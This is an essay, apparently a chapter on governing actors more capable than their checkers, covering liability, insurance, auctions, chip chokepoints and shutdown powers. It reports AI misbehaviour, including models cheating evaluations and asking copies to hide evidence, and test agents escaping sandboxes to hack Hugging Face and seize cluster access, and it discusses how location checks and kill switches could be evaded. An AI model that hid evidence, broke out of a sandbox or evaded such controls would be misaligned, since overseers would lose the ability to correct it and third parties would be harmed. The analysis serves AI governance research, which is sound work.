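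It found some comfort in how obvious the misbehaviour was, since a developer that catches clumsy cheating would probably catch worse. But it said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. OpenAI had told it about cases where the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. A model that learned to do this well would have the same clean record as one that had stopped cheating.

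## Liability, deposits and market mechanisms

METR had to judge which of a model's tricks counted as cheating. A checker can sometimes avoid such judgments by charging the actor for any harm it causes, however it behaved. The actor then chooses its own precautions, which makes sense when it understands the work better than the checker does.

Courts apply two main liability rules to accidents. Under negligence, whoever caused the harm pays only if they took too little care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the behaviour the two rules encourage.

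Suppose a quarry blasts rock near some houses. Using smaller charges would cost it an extra £2,000 per blast and cut the chance of doing £100,000 of damage from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. That saves £4,000 in expected damage, so the quarry should use them. Under strict liability it will, because it pays for the damage. The court only has to find that the blast cracked a wall and what the repair costs. Under negligence, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*, the court must also work out how much care the quarry should have taken and how much it took. If the court gets both right, the quarry takes the same care under either rule. But the quarry can mislead the court about the care it should have taken or did take, like the factory that exaggerated the price of its filter.

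Strict liability also gives people a reason to take precautions that no court could check, such as how often a driver looks in his mirror, and it affects how much they do as well as how carefully they do it. Even careful blasting leaves £1,000 of expected damage per blast (1 per cent of £100,000). Suppose a blast is worth £2,500 to a quarry and the precautions cost £2,000. Under negligence, a careful quarry will go ahead, because its neighbours bear the expected damage. Under strict liability it won't, because it would have to pay for the damage itself. A court could in theory set a proper number of blasts, but Shavell doubted that judges could do this, just as they couldn't say how many miles a person ought to drive.

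The rule has weaknesses. If the quarry pays for everything, the neighbours have less reason to protect themselves, so courts may refuse damages to careless victims, but they must then judge how careful the victims were. Shavell also proved that no liability rule based only on the harm and each side's care can make both strangers choose the right level of the activities that bring them into contact, because that would require each to bear the whole loss. The court must also decide what caused the harm, and the quarry's geologist may blame the crack on subsidence.

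American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as using explosives. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, objects to the requirement that the activity be uncommon.

### When the actor has little to lose

The threat of damages works only up to the amount the actor can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagined an electricity company worth $200 million whose nuclear plant could do $1 billion of harm. Suppose $5 million of extra care each year would cut the yearly chance of such an accident from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. That would reduce expected harm by $9 million a year, so the company ought to pay for it. But the company can't lose more than $200 million, so the care would reduce its own expected loss by only $1.8 million a year, and it doesn't spend the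 money. Any company worth less than about $556 million ($5 million / 0.009) would do the same.

A negligence rule works slightly better here, because a careful company pays no damages. Taking care saves the $200 million company $2 million instead of $1.8 million, and becomes worthwhile for companies worth at least $500 million. Under either rule, the $200 million company may also build a nuclear plant when a coal plant would have been better, since it treats a $1 billion accident as a $200 million one.

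A company can be judgment-proof without being clever, but a clever one can arrange it more easily. It can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing, or pay out its profits before anyone sues.

A rich actor can also escape liability by not getting caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates this problem from that of actors who can't pay, which economists used to treat as the same. If investigators trace only one accident in ten to whoever caused it, $5 million of care saves even a company worth $1 billion only $900,000 in expected damages. Courts could multiply damages by ten to make up for this, as with the inspector's fines, but few companies could pay $10 billion, so the remedy would make more actors judgment-proof.

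### Deposits and insurance

The householder who held back part of the builder's price was in effect holding a deposit. The builder couldn't hide that money or spend it before the roof leaked. Deposits work well for modest, fairly likely harms, but they are expensive for rare disasters. To make $5 million of care worthwhile for the electricity company, a regulator would have to hold a deposit of about $556 million. If that money could have earned 3 percentage points more in the business, the deposit would cost about $17 million a year, nearly twice the expected harm that the care prevents.

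A regulator can instead require a company to hold a minimum amount of assets. This keeps out companies with little to lose, but also some that should go ahead. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude poorer owners who would have been willing to pay the $100,000.

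Compulsory insurance spreads the cost. If the electricity company has to insure against the full $1 billion, a fair premium is $10 million a year without the extra care and $1 million with it. Spending $5 million on the extra care therefore cuts the premium by $9 million, even though the company owns only $200 million. It probably wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would cover harm beyond what it could pay.

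This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company is taking care. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and an accident costs the company nothing, so the company has no financial reason to take care. Without insurance it at least had $200 million at stake. An insurer can easily check whether a plant has installed a safety device, but it may not be able to tell how well the plant trains its operators. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that a minimum-asset rule may be better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe care.

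Compulsory insurance therefore makes the insurer, rather than the court, responsible for judging the actor. Insurers have some advantages, since their own money is at risk and they can refuse to cover a company that won't explain itself. They also learn from past claims, but while car insurers have millions of these, there are none for a disaster that has never happened. If good-faith estimates of its probability range from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the fair premium for $1 billion of cover could be anything from $100,000 to $10 million.

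### Auctions where cunning doesn't help

An insurer has to find out what the company knows, but the company may want to hide it. Some auctions remove the motive to hide information. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder thinks a painting is worth £70 and has one rival. The table shows what she gains or loses.

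| Her bid | Rival bids £60 | Rival bids £80 |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | £0 | £0 |
| £70 | £10 | £0 |
| £90 | £10 | −£10 |

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a bidder who values the item at £70 bids £50, she misses a bargain when her rival bids £60. If she bids £90, she overpays when the rival bids £80. Bidding £70 is never worse than any other bid, because her bid only determines whether she wins, and the rival's bid sets the price. Economists call such a mechanism strategy-proof, meaning that no one can do better than by being honest, whatever the others do.

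A genius who also valued the painting at £70 would bid the same, and learning the rival's bid would gain him nothing. If winners paid their own bids, however, a bidder who could predict the rival's £60 bid would bid £61 and gain £9. Insight into other people also helps in bargaining. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and suggests auctions as one way to allocate resources fairly among AI agents.

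Many people misplay second-price auctions because they don't see why bidding their true value is best. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) identifies the kind of mechanism whose best strategy is easy to see. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a player might depart from her best strategy, the best that could happen if she departs is no better than the worst that could happen if she doesn't.

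A clock auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left, passes this test. When the price reaches £60, the bidder who values the painting at £70 can quit and get nothing, or stay in until £70 and at worst get nothing. The sealed auction fails because a bid of £80 might win the painting for £50, while a bid of £70 might lose. To see that £80 is still no better, she has to notice that these two outcomes can't both happen against the same rival bids.

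Li tested this by having groups of four people bid for cash prizes. In the first five rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of $8.04 in sealed auctions and $3.19 in clock auctions. In the next five rounds, the average differences were $4.99 and $1.77. For comparison, the winner could expect a profit of about $4 if everyone bid honestly.

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) found a similar effect in four AI models, chosen because they still made mistakes. One of Google's open models bid an average of $5.30 too little in sealed auctions for items worth up to $49, but only 30 cents too little in clock auctions. More capable models already bid almost honestly in the sealed format, so the clock mainly helps the weaker player.

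Both auctions assume that the bidders have no other dealings with each other. As Li notes, his model doesn't allow one player to pay another afterwards or to retaliate against him. Suppose three bidders value a painting at £70, £60 and £20. If they bid honestly, the first pays £60. If she pays the second to stay out, she gets the painting for £20, and the two of them can share the £40 saved.

The second-price rule makes spying useless, but it also makes collusion safer. The second bidder has no reason to break this deal, because he would have to outbid her and pay £70 for something worth £60 to him. If winners paid their own bids, she would bid just over £20, and he could cheat her by bidding £30.

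A dishonest auctioneer can defeat the sealed auction too. If the bids are £70 and £60, he can claim that someone else bid £69, and the winner can't tell. Once bidders suspect this, honest bidding is no longer their best strategy. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, asked which auctions a seller would run honestly even if he could cheat without any single bidder noticing. Under their assumptions, only the ascending auction is both strategy-proof and safe in this sense. A seller who invents bids while the price is rising doesn't know when the real bidder will stop, so he may end up keeping the painting.

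Auctioneers do invent bids, a practice the trade calls bidding off the chandelier. *Shill-Proof Auctions* quotes terms from Christie's that let the auctioneer move the bidding backwards or forwards as he chooses. A much more capable auctioneer might predict that the bidder will stop at £70 and push the price to £69. She would still never pay more than the painting was worth to her, but he would take nearly all of her gain. If he also controlled delivery, he could keep both her money and the painting.

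### Buyers who can't judge what they buy

The bidder knew what the painting was worth to her, but buyers often don't know the quality of what they are buying. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how this can destroy a market. Suppose the values of used cars to their owners are spread evenly between zero and £10,000, and each car is worth 50 per cent more to a buyer. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad, and sellers can't prove how good their cars are. At a price of £6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. On average, those cars are worth £3,000 to their owners and £4,500 to buyers, so no buyer will pay £6,000. The same happens at any other price, because the cars on offer are worth, on average, at most three-quarters of the price to buyers. No cars sell, although every sale could have made both sides better off.

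Used-car buyers protect themselves with mechanics' reports, sellers' reputations and warranties. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a warranty as a costly signal. Suppose a repair costs £2,000, and a good car has a 10 per cent chance of needing one while a bad car has a 60 per cent chance. A warranty then costs the good car's owner £200 on average and the bad car's owner £1,200. If buyers will pay £500 more for a car with a warranty, only the good car's owner gains by offering one, so buyers can tell which car is better without inspecting it. This works only if the buyer can find the seller when the car breaks down and the seller can pay for the repair.

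Liability can do the same for a whole trade. Shavell considered restaurant customers who know the average risk of food poisoning but can't tell which kitchens are clean. No restaurant gains by being cleaner than its rivals, because customers won't pay extra for cleanliness they can't see. If restaurants have to compensate anyone they poison, each has a reason to keep clean, and the price of a meal includes the cost of the remaining risk. It then doesn't matter what customers believe about the risk. Shavell makes an exception for harms that money can't repair, such as death, because customers who underestimated that risk would still take more of it than they wanted.

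Repairs and medical treatment are harder, because the customer may not know even afterwards whether she needed what she bought. In a Swiss study published in 2020, researchers sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28 per cent recommended treatment. In Austria, researchers took computers with the same simple fault to repair shops. When they mentioned that insurance would pay, the average bill was more than 80 per cent higher. A warranty doesn't help with this, because the computer works after the overpriced repair.

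Paying a dentist a fixed sum per patient removes the incentive to overtreat but creates one to undertreat. Another remedy is to separate advice from sale, as when a doctor prescribes a drug and an independent pharmacist sells it. A second opinion also helps, unless the second dentist tends to misread the same X-rays as the first.

### When the actor is an AI system

An AI system usually has no money, so the company that built it or the company that uses it pays the damages. Damages can still deter those companies. A company that can't tell whether its system is safe can at least use it less, or keep it away from work where a mistake would be expensive. This is a good reason to prefer strict liability. Under negligence, if a company follows the industry's normal precautions, other people bear any remaining risk, which may be large if nobody knows which precautions work.

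EU law has only partly eased the burden of proof on people harmed by AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law to help them prove fault and causation, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. A separate law, adopted in 2024, makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems, sold from December 2026. Victims still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the system is too complex for them to show one of these, a court can presume it, and the producer, who understands the system best, then has to rebut the presumption.

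Opponents of strict liability for AI argue that developers receive only part of the benefit their systems create, so making them pay for all of the harm would keep useful systems off the market. Suppose a system brings $50 million of benefits, of which the developer earns $10 million, and does $20 million of expected harm. The developer would not release it under strict liability, and society would lose $30 million in net benefits. This is a good argument against making developers pay for every wrong answer a chatbot gives, but a much weaker one against charging them for the risk of a disaster, because few products are beneficial enough to justify that risk.

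The threat of damages deters an AI system only if the system's goals give it a reason to avoid them. The formulas for bonuses and fines assume an actor that wants money. A developer can reward or penalise a system in training, but that deters the system only if its goals respond to the penalty. Kolt, a legal scholar, warns in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which act at great speed and scale.

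In 2024 the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed giving AI systems that have their own goals the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that they would have something to lose and would gain more from trade than from conflict. This might deter a system that needs the courts to protect its property, but it would not deter one that expected to overpower the courts, and owning property could help such a system do so.

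Delay weakens liability even for an owner who cares only about money. At 5 per cent interest, $1 billion of damages due in 30 years is worth about $231 million today. A company with an even chance of still existing then will count it as about $116 million. Some harms may also be hard to trace. If thousands of copies of several companies' systems each nudge a market or an election, a court may never learn whose system did what.

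Insurers could make owners pay earlier, but they would need to know how dangerous the systems are. They can check that a company has locked its servers and kept its logs, but they can't yet check whether training has left a model with a hidden goal. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies, which suggests they doubted they could price the risk.

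Some harms are too large to compensate, because the company responsible may be bankrupt or the victims dead. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts charge for such harms in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company had risked a disaster. Suppose a certain kind of accident usually does $1 million of damage, but one time in 1,000 it would do $100 billion, which very few companies could pay. A court would add $100 million to the damages for each ordinary accident.

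This is a clever answer to the judgment-proof problem, but it depends on the court's estimate of the odds of disaster. If experts put those odds anywhere between one in 100 and one in 100,000, the extra charge could be anywhere between $1 billion and $1 million. The company would know more about the system than the court did, and might use the system to help argue its case. The method also depends on small accidents happening first, so a court could not use it in time if a system did no harm until it could do a great deal.

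## Physical chokepoints

A court can award damages only after the harm is done, and it first has to trace and value that harm. A checker who controls something the actor needs can act earlier. In Britain, the quarry needs a police certificate to buy explosives. If the police refuse, the quarry doesn't blast, and no court has to work out whether it cracked a wall.

A chokepoint is a resource that the actor needs and can't easily replace, and that somebody can deny it. It works well under four conditions:

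- The actor needs the resource for whatever the checker wants to prevent.
- Few parties supply it, so one or two refusals are enough.
- Somebody can see it move, so the actor can't collect it quietly.
- Nothing else does the same job.

The police can't protect the neighbours by controlling explosives alone, because the quarry could split its rock with hydraulic wedges instead. Intelligence helps an actor most in finding substitutes like this, since thinking alone can't produce a material such as plutonium.

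### Uranium, DNA and chips

Every nuclear arsenal relies on plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and physicists know of no easier replacement. Uranium ore is common, but only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, and concentrating it takes a plant full of precisely made centrifuges. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine are known or believed to have them now. Treaties, alliances and the accounting for nuclear material described earlier deserve part of the credit. The chokepoint is weakest against secret plants. In 2010 North Korea surprised a visiting American scientist by showing him a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges.

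DNA synthesis is a weaker chokepoint. Biologists usually order the DNA they need from a company. Many of the larger companies check orders against a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, and verify who the customer is. But dozens of companies in many countries sell DNA, screening began as a voluntary practice, and laboratories can buy machines to make short stretches of DNA themselves.

DNA suppliers can refuse dangerous orders, but unlike plutonium suppliers, they have to work out what each order would do, and a clever customer may be able to disguise a dangerous one. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. After the software makers updated their programs, they flagged on average about 97 per cent of the designs that a computer predicted were most likely to work. The researchers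 tested only the software and didn't make the toxins to check those predictions.

The case for using AI chips as a chokepoint rests on how much computing the most capable models need. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is easier to control than the other things a developer needs. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models almost for free. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA algorithm and failed. Chips are physical objects, and when one person is using all of a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it.

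"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" credits computing power with four properties: regulators can detect it, deny people access to it and measure it, and a few companies dominate its supply. The list doesn't include a lack of substitutes. The paper treats substitutes as a limit on governing AI through computing power, and they cause most of the problems with that approach.

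| | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Made-to-order DNA | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the actor need it? | Yes, for any nuclear weapon | Often, but some work doesn't require an order | Yes, to train the most capable models, but far fewer to run one |
| Are there few suppliers? | A small number of states | No, dozens of companies | Yes, one or two at several stages |
| Can anyone see it move? | Reactors are easy to see, centrifuge halls are not | Only the company that gets the order | Large data centres are easy to see, single chips are not |
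| Is there a substitute? | None in practice | Bench machines | Weaker chips in larger numbers, and better algorithms |

### From the factory to the data centre

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of data-centre graphics chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing outside China.

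| Stage | What a checker can count | Who can refuse | Who can switch it off later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Machines, all from ASML | ASML and the Dutch government | ASML, slowly, by withholding parts and service |
| Chip making | Finished chips, mostly from TSMC | TSMC and the chip's designer | Nobody, unless the chip needs a licence that expires |
| Sale and export | Shipments and serial numbers | Sellers and the US government | Nobody, with the same exception |
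| Data centres | Buildings, power lines and cooling | Planners and power companies | Whoever supplies the power |
| Rented computing | Chip-hours per customer | The cloud company | The cloud company, within minutes |

Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A government can therefore monitor them without monitoring phones and games consoles.

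Large collections of chips are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. In its September 2026 ranking of AI data centres, the research group Epoch AI put the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Someone could bury a much smaller site or put it inside a factory, at extra cost.

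Regulators can use electricity consumption to find where the chips are, but it tells them very little about what the chips are doing. The same building can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or process a bank's records. A cloud company knows more because it can see how many chips each customer is using and how they are connected. Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring these companies to identify large customers and report very large jobs. That would also give regulators sensitive information that spies and competitors would want.

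#### What happened when the United States refused

In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations. The rule set fixed limits on a chip's speed and the speed of its links to other chips, and Nvidia soon sold versions with slower links that fell just outside the rule. The government revised the limits a year later. In 2025 it blocked a weaker chip and then allowed it again, and that December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much stronger one if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

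Smugglers also moved restricted chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had arrived this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a large and uncertain figure suggests that officials weren't tracking individual chips. The controls probably still made chips scarcer and more expensive in China. They also gave Chinese firms a stronger reason to build their own supply chain, though China had been trying to do so long before 2022.

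#### Asking a chip where it is

One remedy is to check the location of each exported chip. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a built-in secret key and sends it back, and the computer times the reply. Singapore and Shanghai are about 3,800 kilometres apart, so even light in a vacuum would take 25 milliseconds to make the round trip. If a computer in Singapore receives the reply 10 milliseconds after sending the number, the chip is not in Shanghai.

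A chip can delay its answer to seem farther away, but it can't seem nearer than it is. This limit is close to a sound mathematical check because it holds for an actor of any ability. The secret key is much less secure. If someone extracts it, a computer in Singapore can answer for a chip that is working in Shanghai. The protection then depends on how well the chip's designers have hidden the key, so the actor's ability matters again.

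The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have some way of verifying their location. By December, Nvidia had built software for this, but installation was optional, and smugglers presumably would not install it.

Governments that agreed to limit AI would need to know what one another's chips were doing, as well as where they were. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find out. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. If each independently missed half of all violations, fewer than 2 per cent would escape all six. But many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a serious attacker.

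### Keys held apart

Whoever controls a chokepoint may be careless, corrupt or wrong. To guard against this, American nuclear missile launch centres require two officers to each turn a key, with the switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule is useful even if neither officer is especially wise, because it stops a lone madman or thief from launching.

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key among several people so that no one person has any of it. If the key is 7, it can be hidden in a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. A regulator gets the height of the line at *x* = 1, which is 10, the developer gets its height at *x* = 2, which is 13, and an auditor gets its height at *x* = 3, which is 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One person alone can't, because lines through a single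 point can cross the axis anywhere.

The real method uses a form of arithmetic in which seeing one share leaves every possible secret exactly as likely as before. Unlike RSA's, its security doesn't depend on limits to the actor's abilities, so even an actor with unlimited intelligence couldn't extract the secret from a single share.

Sastry and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which chips would begin a very large training run only after several parties had signed it. Suppose each of three keyholders independently has a 10 per cent chance of approving a dangerous run and a 10 per cent chance of blocking a safe one.

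| Signatures required | Dangerous runs that go ahead | Safe runs that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Requiring two of three keyholders to agree seems like a good tradeoff, as long as their errors are independent and the actor can't persuade or replace them. Sastry and colleagues add that the proposal is speculative, and that a veto over training runs would give its holders great power over a whole industry.

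Keys that start something have an advantage over a button that stops it, because nothing happens if the keyholders do nothing. The same paper describes chips that carry a digital licence, which a regulator renews from time to time. A chip would stop or slow down if its licence expired. The hardware would therefore enforce the burden of proof, since the owner would have to keep earning permission. But a fault in the regulator's computers could stop every chip in the country, and a hacker or hostile AI system that took control of the licences could do so deliberately.

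### How a threshold wears away

In 2023 an American executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in a law later that year.

The figure stays fixed while developers find ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years from now (10²⁶ / 27). The law won't cover the later model, even though it will have the same capabilities that worried the lawmakers.

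Nobody knows precisely how fast the computing needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that the computing needed to match an early image-recognition program had halved every 16 months. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months, though anything from five to 14 months fitted the data. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the current improvement was about fourfold a year.

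| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Operations needed after three years, starting from 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2020 | 1.7 times | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Language models, slow end | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Language models, middle | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Language models, fast end | 5.3 times | 7 × 10²³ |

Even the slowest of these rates takes the model well below the threshold, and one real case falls towards the slower end. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which did better on most standard tests after roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 chips with slower links between them, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export rule.

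Erosion also makes training runs harder to detect by satellite. At the operating speed Sastry and colleagues assume for an H100 chip, completing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 43,000 chips drawing about 55 megawatts. After three years of threefold annual improvement, the same job takes about 1,600 chips and 2 megawatts, roughly the power a small factory uses.

Chips are also getting cheaper, with the computing a dollar buys doubling every two to two and a half years. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting enough computing for a 10²⁶ run costs at least $100 million. Threefold yearly savings and cheaper chips would together cut a $100 million cost to about $1.5 million in three years. Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but they would soon be regulating start-ups and university laboratories, most of them harmless.

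Sastry and colleagues expected this problem and pointed out that the most capable models of any year will still need the most computing, so only a few developers will be able to build them, and a government can keep watching those developers. That is a good answer if the danger comes from having more capable models than others, or if defenders can use the strongest models to protect everyone from the weaker ones, but a poor one if models above a certain level of ability are dangerous in anybody's hands.

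Some dangerous abilities may not need much computing. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Researchers spent $200 and used a single chip to remove most of the safety training from a model Meta published.

Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but nobody has found a minimum amount of computing for a capable AI system. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently allows a great deal of thinking on very little power. A more capable AI system could also help find ways to use less computing, which would weaken the chokepoint meant to constrain it.

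### Walls made of software

Chips and cables are physical, but most of the barriers around an AI system are programs. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' ability to break into software. It ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without some of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), agents began reaching the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began containing it the next day.

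OpenAI published the report itself, but outsiders also investigated the incident. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes agents using an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack over several days.

The agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass the test, though no one had told them to. Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

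The sandboxes had some outside access because some of the work needed software or web pages from outside. A program controlled what could pass, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. A capable actor needs only one such flaw, and it can search for as long as the machine is running.

A computer with no network cable or radio link has no connection for a remote attacker to find. This isolation is very inconvenient, and it still depends on people's behavior. The control computers at Iran's centrifuge plant had no internet connection, but by 2010 a hostile program called Stuxnet had reached the plant, probably on somebody's USB stick.

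OpenAI regained control mainly by withholding resources. It stopped the runs of that test, quarantined the model chiefly responsible, and delayed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. The largest planned run, which had been delayed, restarted on 28 August.

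These measures required OpenAI to control its own computers, but not to outargue or understand the model. The agents had begun to undermine that control, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. An order to stop is a message to a program, and an actor that controls the program might ignore it. Cutting the electricity doesn't depend on that program, unless the power switch is also connected to the network.

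### Turning it off in time

On 23 July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill to make sure that such a switch exists. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day.

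The bill covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. A dollar threshold becomes outdated faster than one set in operations, because cheaper chips weaken it as well as better algorithms. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test and ended on another company's servers, so lawyers could argue about whether it counted. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its sponsors probably did not have the attack in mind.

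One case suggests that a government can have a hosted model switched off quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. The order took effect on 12 June and ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Access then returned worldwide (Fortune, 2026). Stopping a system that resists would be harder than getting a company to obey, which is all this case tested.

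#### Dependence

It also lasted less than three weeks, and customers could use other companies' models. Suppose a city hands its ambulance dispatch to an AI system that saves 20 more lives a month than the old control room did. Officials then learn of a 1 per cent chance that the system is about to cause a disaster that would kill 1,000 people. The expected loss is 10 lives if they leave it on and 20 if they switch it off for a month to investigate. They will leave it on, and on those figures they would be right.

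If the city has kept a good control room staffed, so that a month without the system would lead to only two deaths, officials will switch it off. The power to shut down a system therefore depends on what is ready to replace it. The bill accounts for this by directing officials to consider moving work to a backup or an earlier version of the model, and to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. But a standby control room costs money every year and seems wasteful until it is needed, and its dispatchers lose their skills without practice.

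#### Copies

Anthropic could withdraw its models because customers used them through systems it controlled. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't withdraw them. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but Sastry and colleagues think a few dozen might be enough to run one copy. A chip chokepoint that works well against training a model is therefore weak against running a stolen or published one.

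OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including openly available ones, will soon match those that broke into Hugging Face. Once that happens, a shutdown order to one company will still leave other people with the same ability.

#### Harm before anyone acts

The agents had internet access for 11 days before OpenAI detected the activity that led to their discovery. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, a team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI took an affected service offline. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

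OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but the people able to do so didn't know that they should. Its monitoring system now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That would cut the delay from 11 days to about an hour, provided the monitoring software recognises the activity.

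Even an hour can be too long to wait before pausing a model. Copying a terabyte of model weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take about 13 minutes, and pausing the original afterwards wouldn't affect the copy. Over a cable physically limited to one megabit a second, the same copy would take about three months. That cable could still carry some 20,000 words of text a second, which is more than most research teams could read.

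## What happens to all the checks as the gap widens

A cable that carries one megabit a second slows a very capable actor as much as any other. Most other checks weaken as the actor becomes more capable, because at some point they rely on a person to judge an argument, inspect a record, turn a key or write a rule. How fast they weaken depends on the task, and researchers have begun to measure it.

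### Measuring the gap

The Elo system measures the gap in skill between two chess players by the difference in their ratings. If your opponent is *d* points ahead of you, your chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)). Equal players each win half the time. A player who is 200 points behind wins 24 per cent of the time, one who is 400 behind wins 9 per cent, and one who is 800 behind wins 1 per cent.

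Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied this to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Scalable oversight means methods by which weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems. They gave each model a rating for general ability, from a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. In each of several games, they also gave it one rating as the checker and another as the actor trying to get past the checker.

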